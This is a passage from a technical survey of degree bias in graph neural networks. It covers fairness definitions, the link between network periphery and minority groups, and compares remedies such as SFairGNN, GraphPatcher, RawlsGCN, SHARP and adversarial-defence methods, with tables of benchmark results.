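Liu and colleagues carried both group measures over to degree. They start from a generalised degree that also counts connections further out:

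deg_r(i) = [**A**^r **1**]_i,

where **A** is the adjacency matrix and **1** is a column of ones. This is the number of walks of r steps that start at node i, and for r = 1 it is the ordinary degree. In the seven-node graph, the values for r = 2 are 5 for A, 4 for B, 6 for E, 3 for F and 2 for G. B thus ranks above F, although it has only half as many links.

Liu and colleagues call this a measure of how rich a node's surroundings are. It can be misleading for hubs with isolated neighbours, because it also counts walks that return to their start. Four of A's five walks go to a neighbour and straight back, and only one reaches a new node, F.

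Liu and colleagues then divide the nodes into groups by generalised degree and define two conditions. Degree statistical parity requires the model to predict any given class at the same rate in every group. Degree equal opportunity requires that nodes of any given class have the same chance of a correct prediction in every group. They recommend against using one group per degree value, because some groups would have very few nodes, and nodes with 9 and 10 links should be in a similar situation. They say that comparing the nodes with the smallest and largest degrees may be enough in practice.

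Degree statistical parity is hard to justify when classes differ in degree. On Tolokers, 28 per cent of the best-connected fifth of workers were banned, compared with 17 per cent of the least-connected fifth, so a perfect model would violate degree statistical parity by 11 points. A model that never predicts a ban would satisfy both degree statistical parity and degree equal opportunity, because in both groups it classifies every banned worker incorrectly and every other worker correctly. Yet its accuracy would be 11 points lower on the well-connected workers, because more of them were banned. The head–tail gap in accuracy therefore depends on both how well a model recognises each class at each degree and how common the classes are there. Degree equal opportunity removes the effect of class frequency, which makes it the better measure of whether the model treats nodes of different degree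 differently, provided that the model's overall performance is also checked.

### When minorities are at the edge

If members of a minority tend to have few links, a model that is less accurate for people with few links will also be less accurate for the minority. Suppose a model is 70 per cent accurate for people with few links and 90 per cent accurate for everyone else, whatever their group. If 60 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the majority have few links, accuracy is 78 per cent for the minority and 86 per cent for the majority. Closing the accuracy gap between people with few links and everyone else would also close the gap between the two groups.

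Han and colleagues write that people from underprivileged communities are commonly at the periphery of social networks, but they cite no evidence for this. A small model suggests that it depends on who links to whom. In the model, a fifth of the population belongs to a minority, and everyone starts one link. If people are four times as likely to choose a given member of their own group as a given member of the other, minority members receive 0.74 links on average and majority members 1.07. If people prefer the other group just as strongly, the figures are 2.06 and 0.74. Homophily can thus push a minority towards the periphery. It also helps a sensitive attribute spread through links, so the two biases may well occur together in homophilic social networks.

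Recommendation algorithms can then widen the difference in degree between social groups. *Networked Inequality* describes earlier work in which an algorithm based on random walks did this in model networks where well-connected people attract new links faster.

Not every fairness dataset is a social network, though. In the Credit network that Lu and colleagues used, a link means that two card holders spend and repay in similar ways, and links in their Income network also represent similarity. A person with few links in either network has unusual records, which may have nothing to do with exclusion.

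The Tolokers tests come close to a joint audit, but Guo and colleagues measured the gap by education and the gap by degree separately. Finding out how much of one gap is due to the other would require comparing the education groups at equal degree. In the 78 and 86 per cent example, the difference between groups would then disappear. If a difference remained, position could explain only part of the original gap.

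### Is a position gap unfair?

One argument against calling bias by position unfair is that a model can't use information it doesn't have. In the noise-averaging example, no classifier that sees only the average over neighbours can get below 31 per cent errors for a node with one neighbour. Equal error rates would therefore require worse predictions for well-connected nodes, which helps nobody. Another argument is that degree is not a protected characteristic like race or sex. This argument is weaker where a minority is concentrated at the periphery of the graph, since discrimination law in many countries also covers neutral criteria that put a protected group at a disadvantage.

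Liu and colleagues argue that position itself can be an unearned advantage. A basketball player with many followers may earn a higher salary than an equally good player with few, and an early lead in citations attracts more citations. They want people of comparable competence to get similar outcomes, regardless of their degree in the graph.

Degree equal opportunity doesn't achieve that aim, though the aim is reasonable. If followers do raise salaries, the popular player's true label is "high salary", and a model that predicts it is correct. The unfairness is in the label, which equal opportunity takes as given. Degree statistical parity would counteract it, but would also make the model predict some actual salaries wrongly. Liu and colleagues' examples are mostly about advantages that exist before any model makes a prediction, while their experiments, like most work on degree bias, concern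 how well a model classifies nodes.

The argument from missing information applies to only some of the errors. A low-degree paper may be far from a labelled node because of how somebody chose which nodes to label, or a model may rely on a misleading neighbour when the paper's own text would have given the right answer. Better choices could avoid such errors without making predictions for anyone else worse, and if the errors harm people, those people have a fair complaint. For the remaining errors, reporting lower confidence or asking a person to check would make more sense than forcing equal error rates.

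It also matters whether predictions affect future links. If a search engine files a new paper under the wrong topic, researchers who would have cited it may never see it, so its degree stays low. A one-off study that sorts old papers by topic has no such effect.

### Harms that researchers expect

Subramonian and colleagues expect people who write little-cited papers to lose out, along with junior researchers looking for collaborators, makers of new or niche products, and people who write short or standalone websites. Han and colleagues warn that people at the edge of a network could face discrimination in life-changing decisions.

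These are expectations about what would happen if someone used such models. The experiments measured errors on standard datasets, not the effects of those errors on people. The citation experiments directly measured misfiled papers, but the lost recognition for their authors is an inference. The claim about junior researchers requires a larger inference, because the models in the co-authorship experiments predicted a researcher's field, not whether two people should work together.

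To document a harm, researchers would need error rates by node degree from a system in use, and evidence of what happened to the people it misclassified.

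## Methods that narrow the accuracy gap

A method can narrow the accuracy gap by improving predictions for peripheral nodes or by worsening them for central ones, and most fairness scores don't show which has happened. Kang and colleagues compared eight methods on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages grouped into five classes by traffic. REDRESS, which is designed to treat similar nodes alike, had the smallest differences in loss between degree groups, but it classified only 24 per cent of the pages correctly, compared with 60 per cent for an ordinary GCN. A small gap is therefore of little use unless accuracy rises for peripheral nodes and stays roughly the same for central ones.

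Most remedies address a single cause. Some give peripheral nodes more neighbours, while others change the weights, the training, the labels or the links.

### SFairGNN: more distant neighbours

Han and colleagues designed SFairGNN for nodes with low closeness or eigenvector centrality. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the centrality of every node and compare it with a threshold, the margin line. Nodes at or below the line count as peripheral.
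2. Copy the network without the links that join two central nodes. In this copy, find the nodes within reach in two steps and in three, and treat them as additional neighbours.
3. In each layer, compute one attention average over the direct neighbours, one over the two-step neighbours and one over the three-step neighbours, each with its own weight matrix. Then merge the three vectors by keeping the largest value in each position.

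In matrix form, step 2 replaces the adjacency matrix **A** with

Ã_ij = **A**_ij if s_i ≤ line or s_j ≤ line, and 0 otherwise,

where s_i is the centrality of node i. The non-zero entries of Ã² and Ã³ then mark the additional neighbours. Direct neighbours still come from the original network.

The closeness threshold that separates central from peripheral nodes determines whether the expansion connects the periphery of a network to its centre. In the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G, a threshold of 0.5 makes A and E central, so the copy of the graph omits the link between them. B gains C and D as two-step neighbours, and G gains E, but G can't gain A because every path between them uses the missing link. With a threshold of 0.62, E counts as peripheral, the link stays, and G reaches A in three steps.

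Han and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, and accuracy varied least between centrality bins when the cutoff was near the middle. They suggest that a low cutoff helps too few nodes, while a high one adds too many irrelevant neighbours. Expanding neighbourhoods to three or four steps generally made accuracy more even, but going further lowered accuracy.

These are the results for closeness, with accuracy and spread across bins in percentage points:

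| Network | Accuracy: GCN | SFairGNN | Spread: GCN | SFairGNN | Correlation: GCN | SFairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.00 | 77.65 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 0.105 | 0.008 |
| CiteSeer | 54.03 | 53.67 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.145 | 0.129 |
| PubMed | 77.44 | 78.85 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| CoraFull | 49.23 | 50.24 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 0.248 | 0.158 |
| Physics | 90.64 | 91.12 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
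| Photo | 90.66 | 88.89 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 0.200 | 0.102 |

The correlation between closeness and correct classification fell on all six networks, and overall accuracy rose on four. The most striking result is the near-zero correlation on Cora, but it is one of the least certain because Cora's test set is so small. The smaller fall on Physics is better evidence because Physics has far more test nodes.

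The table doesn't show who gained, but a rough estimate is possible if accuracy changes evenly from the least central fifth of nodes to the most central. On Cora, PubMed and CoraFull, the least central fifth would then gain 6 to 8 points and the most central fifth would lose 3 to 5. On CiteSeer, both changes would be about 1 point. On Photo, the least central products would gain only 2 points while the most central would lose 5, so most of the lower correlation there comes from worse predictions for central products. (The estimate doesn't work for Physics, where accuracy can't follow a straight line.)

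Results for eigenvector centrality are more mixed. The correlation on Cora fell from 0.099 to almost zero, but the spread rose from 10.0 to 11.1 points. On PubMed the correlation barely changed. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CoraFull and 2.9 on Photo, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim that SFairGNN preserves overall performance.

All of these models used random vectors instead of real features, so the benefit may be smaller in normal use, where a model can also use text. None of the six networks is heterophilic. On a network with evenly mixed links, additional neighbours could dilute the information in a node's own features.

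SFairGNN needs three weight matrices per layer instead of one, and longer lists of neighbours, but it computes centrality only once. Han and colleagues decided against putting a fairness penalty in the loss, partly because recalculating centrality at every training step would take too much computation. They also point out that training with a direct penalty could easily meet the fairness target by making predictions for central nodes worse. The figures for Photo suggest that adding neighbours doesn't prevent this either.

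### GraphPatcher: virtual neighbours

Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPatcher*, leave a trained model unchanged and add invented neighbours when it makes a prediction. A second, smaller network generates the features of these virtual neighbours. It learns to do so from nodes whose links the researchers have deliberately removed:

1. Train an ordinary graph neural network and freeze its weights.
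2. Take a training node together with all nodes close enough to affect its prediction. Make several damaged versions by dropping each direct neighbour with a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3.
3. Start with the most damaged version and generate one virtual neighbour. Adjust the generator so that the frozen network's prediction comes close to its prediction for the next, less damaged version.
4. Add another virtual neighbour and repeat, until the final prediction matches the one for the undamaged neighbourhood.

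Random deletion can leave very different neighbourhoods, so at each level of damage the generator trains on ten random versions instead of one. The gradual repair also exposes it to well-connected nodes. Ju and colleagues argue that methods trained mostly on damaged neighbourhoods lose accuracy on high-degree nodes because few such nodes appear in their training.

When making predictions, GraphPatcher adds virtual neighbours to every node, so there is no need to choose a degree below which a node needs help. On Cora, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 78.1 per cent for the third of nodes with the fewest links and from 86.8 to 88.0 per cent for the third with the most, narrowing the gap from 13.6 to 9.9 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose from 81.2 to 84.2 per cent.

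On PubMed, both thirds also gained accuracy, but the high-degree third gained more (3.0 points against 2.1), so the gap widened from 4.0 to 4.9 points. The method would therefore fail on a fairness score, even though it left neither group worse off. On ogbn-arxiv, the gap remained above 16 points.

The generator can't add information about a node that isn't already in the node's surroundings, so the improvement must come from patterns learned in training, such as which words usually appear near a paper with a given text. The generated data can also make up much of the weight in a node's update. If spoke B in the seven-node graph received three virtual neighbours, they would account for 70 per cent of the total weight in its first GCN update, and the hub for only 15 per cent. This could be harmful for nodes that are unusual for their class, but average accuracies wouldn't reveal it.

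The method also improved accuracy on low-degree nodes with other models, by an average of 1.1 points with GraphSAGE and 1.7 with GAT, compared with 2.2 with GCN. GRAND, a model that already alters the graph randomly during training, still gained 4.2 points on low-degree PubMed papers. The accuracy gains levelled off after about four virtual neighbours.

Extracting a small graph around each node takes the most computation. Ju and colleagues do this once and save the results to disk. The original model does not need to be retrained, which helps a company that uses the same model for several purposes.

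### RawlsGCN: equal weight for every node

In a GCN, well-connected nodes tend to have larger sums of filter weights, which gives them more influence on each training step. Kang and colleagues remove this difference with a filter in which every row and every column adds up to one. They start from the ordinary GCN filter Â and repeat two calculations until the numbers settle:

c = 1/(Âᵀr) and r = 1/(Âc).

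Here r and c are lists of scaling factors for the rows and columns, r starts out as all ones, and the divisions apply to each entry separately. The balanced filter is

P = diag(r) Â diag(c).

In the seven-node graph, the balanced filter updates B with a weight of 0.76 on itself and 0.24 on the hub, instead of 0.50 and 0.32. The hub's weight on itself is only 0.08. Plain averaging would also make the weights in each node's update add up to one, but the hub's weights across all updates would add up to 2.03. With the balanced filter, each node's weights across all updates also add up to one, so every node has the same total influence.

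Kang and colleagues propose two versions of RawlsGCN. RawlsGCN-Graph uses the balanced filter throughout, while RawlsGCN-Grad uses it only to calculate the gradient and keeps the GCN filter for predictions. Kang and colleagues measure bias by averaging the loss over all nodes of each degree, then taking the variance of those averages.

The next table compares GCN with RawlsGCN-Graph and with a simpler variant that rescales only the rows, which is close to plain averaging. Accuracy is in per cent.

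| Network | Accuracy: GCN | Balanced | Rows only | Bias: GCN | Balanced | Rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 80.1 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 0.392 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| Citeseer | 68.6 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 0.353 | 0.196 | 0.240 |
| Coauthor CS | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Coauthor Physics | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Amazon Computers | 64.8 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 0.353 | 0.121 | 0.092 |
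| Amazon Photo | 79.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 0.646 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

Balancing reduced the bias on every network, and on the two product networks it also raised accuracy by 9 and 15 points. On Photo, accuracy rose both for products with few links and for those with many. Straight lines fitted to the results give gains of about 7 points for products with 10 links and 3 points for products with 50. On Cora-ML, however, accuracy fell by 3 points.

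Rescaling only the rows worked about as well. It gave a lower bias than the balanced filter on three of the six networks and avoided most of the loss on Cora-ML. Equal column sums therefore seem to add little when the new filter is used throughout. They matter more in RawlsGCN-Grad. Its bias on Photo was 0.186 with equal row and column sums, but 0.852 with equal row sums alone, which is worse than an ordinary GCN.

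Because the measure uses loss, part of the improvement may come from better-calibrated confidence, but that can't explain the large gains in accuracy on the product networks. The GCN apparently learned poorly on those networks, and rescaling its filter fixed much of the problem.

The method adds almost no computation. Training on Photo took 12 seconds with the balanced filter and 13 with the ordinary one. Both filters have the same number of non-zero weights, and the time needed to compute the balanced filter is proportional to the size of the network.

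### Corrections that depend on degree

DegFairGNN, by Liu and colleagues, adds a learned correction to what each node receives from its neighbours in every layer. A degree threshold K splits the training nodes into a low-degree and a high-degree group. For each node, the layer summarises the surroundings in a vector called the context. One learned function turns the contexts of low-degree nodes into corrections, and another does the same for high-degree nodes. During training, a penalty encourages similar average predictions in both groups.

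Liu and colleagues reported that their method improved accuracy and fairness on three networks. They found that removing the separate functions for the two groups usually made fairness worse, and that removing the steps that adapt the corrections to each context reduced both fairness and accuracy.

Two of the three networks used to test DegFairGNN, Chameleon and Squirrel, are heterophilic, so in that respect the test was harder than for most remedies. But the classes in those two networks are levels of page traffic, and the classes in the third, EMNLP, are based on how often other papers cite each conference paper. Popular pages and papers probably have more links, so degree may be a legitimate clue to the class. Penalizing differences in average predictions between degree groups can then push the model away from correct answers.

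The 2023 survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* calls the use of degree as a sensitive attribute problematic. The threshold is a more practical weakness because, with K set at 5, different functions would correct nodes with five and six links, while the same function would correct nodes with six and 600.

CAFIN (Arun, Aanegola and colleagues, 2023) uses node centrality to adjust the training of unsupervised GraphSAGE models. It reduced disparities in performance by 18 to 80 per cent, depending on the network, with a small loss of accuracy.

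### SHARP: more weight for hard comparisons

SHARP, which Hu and colleagues published in June 2025, uses contrastive learning. The basic procedure makes two altered copies of a network by deleting random links and hiding random features. A graph neural network then learns to represent the two versions of each node similarly and different nodes differently. Because a node's links differ between the copies, the model can't rely too heavily on any one link.

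Evidence that this narrows the gap on its own is mixed. Ju and colleagues tested DGI, a related method that learns without labels. On Wiki-CS, the accuracy gap between the high-degree and low-degree thirds of nodes was 5.2 points for DGI and 10.4 for a GCN, but almost half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on high-degree nodes. On PubMed, DGI had the larger gap, at 5.5 points compared with 4.0 for the GCN.

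SHARP changes which nodes the model compares and how much each comparison counts. A node should resemble all training nodes of its own class, not just its own altered copy, which gives low-degree nodes many more examples to learn from. Among nodes of other classes, those that look most similar count most. The weight for such a pair is

w_ij = β S_ij / S̄_i,

where S_ij is the similarity of the two representations, S̄_i is the average similarity of node i to others, and β is a constant. A paper from another class that looks twice as similar as average thus gets twice the average weight.

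The formula doesn't include degree, but low-degree nodes still benefit because they appear more often among these hard cases. Hu and colleagues looked at the five hardest nodes from other classes for each node and found that low-degree nodes made up a larger share of them than of the whole network.

If some training nodes lack labels, the model first learns from the labelled ones and predicts classes for the rest. It then continues training with these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Finally, a simple classifier assigns each test node to a class based on its learned representation.

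On PubMed, SHARP raised the F1 score for papers with one link from 83.6 per cent (for an ordinary GAT) to 87.1. The average for papers with three to seven links rose from 91.3 to 93.7 per cent, so the gap narrowed only from 7.7 to 6.6 points. On Cora, papers with one link gained over 10 per cent.

SHARP also scored higher overall than a GCN on all four networks, by 3.6 points on Cora and 0.8 on Wiki-CS. With half of the training labels missing, it scored 85.0 per cent on Cora, compared with 83.4 for a GCN trained with all the labels. Hu and colleagues warn that the benefit is limited when less than about 30 per cent of the training data has labels. They tested three citation networks and one network of Wikipedia articles, all homophilic.

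### Filling in missing labels

Tang and colleagues, who first described degree bias, also proposed a remedy called SL-DSGCN. It uses a recurrent neural network to generate somewhat different weight matrices for nodes of different degrees. A second network assigns pseudo-labels to unlabelled nodes so that more low-degree nodes have a labelled neighbour. This second network also estimates how uncertain each pseudo-label is, and the more uncertain ones get less weight in training.

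Adding pseudo-labels to randomly chosen nodes could widen the accuracy gap at first. When 5 per cent of nodes are labelled, a node with ten links is 35 percentage points more likely to have a labelled neighbour than a node with one link. At 20 per cent, the difference is 69 points, and it starts to shrink once the share passes about 23 per cent. The new labels would also be wrong more often for low-degree nodes, which is why the uncertainty estimates matter.

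Tang and colleagues reported large gains for low-degree nodes and better overall accuracy than competing methods on three networks. Their code wasn't publicly available, and when Kang and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, it classified only 30 per cent of Cora-ML correctly and took 45 minutes to train on Photo. But that version used only the degree-specific weights, without the pseudo-labels, and a drop in a GCN's accuracy from 80 to 30 per cent suggests a failed training run more than an inherent flaw.

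LPSL, by Han, Shi and colleagues, doesn't add labels. It changes the graph so that every node has the same label proximity score, which measures a node's total closeness to the labelled nodes. To do this, it looks for a new matrix of weights B that minimises

‖I − B‖² + λ tr(BᵀLB), subject to Σ_j B_ij = c for every node i,

where j runs over the labelled nodes and L is the identity matrix minus the GCN filter without self-links. The first term keeps much of each node's weight on itself. The second encourages linked nodes to have similar weights. Without the constraint, the solution would be the personalised PageRank matrix, apart from a constant factor. The constraint makes every node draw the same total weight c from labelled nodes.

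If C is the only labelled node in the seven-node graph, hub A has a score of 1.88 and F has 0.69. Equalising the scores makes F take relatively more weight from C than its position would give it. This can help F's prediction if F and C belong to the same class, but makes it worse if they don't. LPSL therefore depends on homophily, even though it directly targets an unequal supply of labels.

Han, Shi and colleagues found that LPSL made accuracy more even across label proximity groups and improved the accuracy of the models they combined it with. The main drawback is the size of B. A full matrix would have 7.3 million entries for Cora and almost 29 billion for ogbn-arxiv, so they add a penalty that sets most entries to zero.

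### Sending selected nodes to a language model

Giving a node more neighbours may not help when its neighbours are misleading. GLANCE, which Loveland, Yang and Koutra proposed in October 2025, instead sends such nodes to a large language model. A graph neural network first processes every node. A small additional network, the router, then uses easily computed information about each node to select which ones to send to the language model, which receives the node's text and some of its neighbours' text. GLANCE combines both results to make the final prediction.

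The router can't learn by ordinary gradient descent because the decision to query the language model is binary. Instead, it learns by comparing the outcomes with and without a query, with a penalty for querying. This trains the router to send a node only when the language model is likely to improve the prediction.

GLANCE improved accuracy on heterophilic nodes by up to 13 per cent and had the best overall performance. Its benefit for low-degree nodes is less certain, because when Loveland and colleagues replaced a GCN's predictions with a language model's for selected papers, choosing papers with few links was hardly better than choosing at random. GLANCE should reduce degree bias mainly where low-degree nodes have misleading neighbours.

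Sending only some nodes reduces the number of queries, but even 15 per cent of ogbn-arxiv would be about 25,000 papers. The method also needs nodes with text, so it would be of little use in a network whose nodes have only numerical features.

### Degree bias in defences against tampering

An attacker can add false links to mislead a graph neural network, and low-degree nodes are especially vulnerable. One false link makes up half the neighbourhood of a node with one real link, but only an eleventh for a node with ten. Defences remove suspicious links or reduce their influence. Fang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (April 2025) that these defences also do worse on low-degree nodes.

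They used an attack called Metattack to add false links equal to 25 per cent of the original number. These are the accuracies afterwards, in per cent, for all test nodes and for those with at most five links:

| Method | Cora: all | Up to 5 links | Citeseer: all | Up to 5 links | PubMed: all | Up to 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 45.7 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
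| Jaccard | 72.3 | 71.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| SVD | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| De2GNN | 75.4 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

Jaccard deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, and SVD keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix. Fang and colleagues propose De2GNN.

The differences between "all" and "up to 5 links" look small because most nodes belong to both groups. If four-fifths of Cora's papers had at most five links, Jaccard's 1-point difference would mean a gap of about 5 points between those papers and the rest. Accuracy broken down by individual degree showed the bias more clearly. The bias isn't universal, since SVD did slightly better on low-degree nodes in PubMed.

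De2GNN combines removing links with adding neighbours. It deletes links between dissimilar nodes and trains a temporary model on the cleaned graph. If this model classifies a low-degree node confidently, De2GNN connects that node to a few others that probably belong to the same class. It also builds a second graph that connects nodes with similar features and ignores the original links, so false links can't affect it. A graph neural network processes each version, and an attention mechanism weights the results separately for each node.

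The cleaning matters most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on Cora's low-degree nodes from 74.9 to 62.7 per cent, while leaving out the additional links lowered it only to 71.8 per cent. Adding more than a few neighbours did not help further, perhaps because the temporary model also makes mistakes.

On the original Cora network, which nobody had tampered with, De2GNN was less accurate than a GCN. It correctly classified 82.4 per cent of all nodes and the same percentage of low-degree nodes, compared with 83.4 and 83.2 per cent for the GCN. The gap almost disappeared, but accuracy on low-degree nodes fell. Fang and colleagues tested only homophilic networks. In a heterophilic network, deleting links between dissimilar nodes could remove real links that help to identify a node's class.

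### Comparing remedies under one protocol

Most researchers compare their own method with models that don't correct for the bias, using networks and labels they chose themselves. Ju and colleagues provide one of the more useful comparisons because they tested several methods on the same nine networks and reported accuracy for both the lowest-degree and highest-degree nodes.

Besides GraphPatcher, three of the methods compared specifically target low-degree nodes. Cold Brew finds existing nodes to serve as additional neighbours. Tail-GNN learns from well-connected nodes what information low-degree nodes lack. TuneUp takes a trained model and trains it further, using pseudo-labels, on a graph with many links removed. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to a GCN, in percentage points, for the third of nodes with the fewest links and the third with the most.

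| Method | Homophilic networks: fewest links | Most links | Chameleon and Actor: fewest links | Most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Brew | +0.7 | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Tail-GNN | −1.2 | −3.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| TuneUp | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| GraphPatcher | +2.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 |

(There are seven homophilic networks. Tail-GNN's averages cover only six, because it ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv.)

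Cold Brew narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse on high-degree nodes. On Wiki-CS it gained 1 point of accuracy on low-degree articles and lost 11 on high-degree ones, which left the high-degree articles with the lower accuracy. GraphPatcher was the only one of the four methods that clearly helped low-degree nodes without harming the others on average.

The two heterophilic networks were a weak test of GraphPatcher because they had almost no degree bias to remove. The GCN's accuracy on low-degree and high-degree nodes differed by at most 0.1 points. The results on these networks mainly show that GraphPatcher did no harm.

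RawlsGCN did much worse on Chameleon, where the balanced filter reduced the variance in loss from 0.504 to 0.098 but accuracy fell from 60 to 51 per cent. Pages with many links may well have more traffic, and a GCN can use this because its weights add up to more for well-connected pages. The balanced filter removes that difference, so it may also remove a useful signal.

Results for the same remedy can also change with the test conditions. Kang and colleagues found that Tail-GNN raised overall accuracy on Amazon Photo by 6.4 points with 20 labelled products per category, while Ju and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points with 10 per cent of products labelled. Ju and colleagues also wrote their own version of TuneUp because its code was not yet available.

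Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested DegFairGT, a graph transformer that adds links between distant nodes with similar roles, against DegFairGNN and several contrastive methods on six networks. DegFairGT performed best on both fairness and classification. But like Kang and Ju, they were testing their own method, and people usually know best how to tune the method they invented. The GRL-Safety benchmark (2026) avoids this problem, but it covers only methods without a correction for degree bias. Running the methods with a correction on its eight networks, with the same labels and the same definition of head and tail, would give a fairer ranking.
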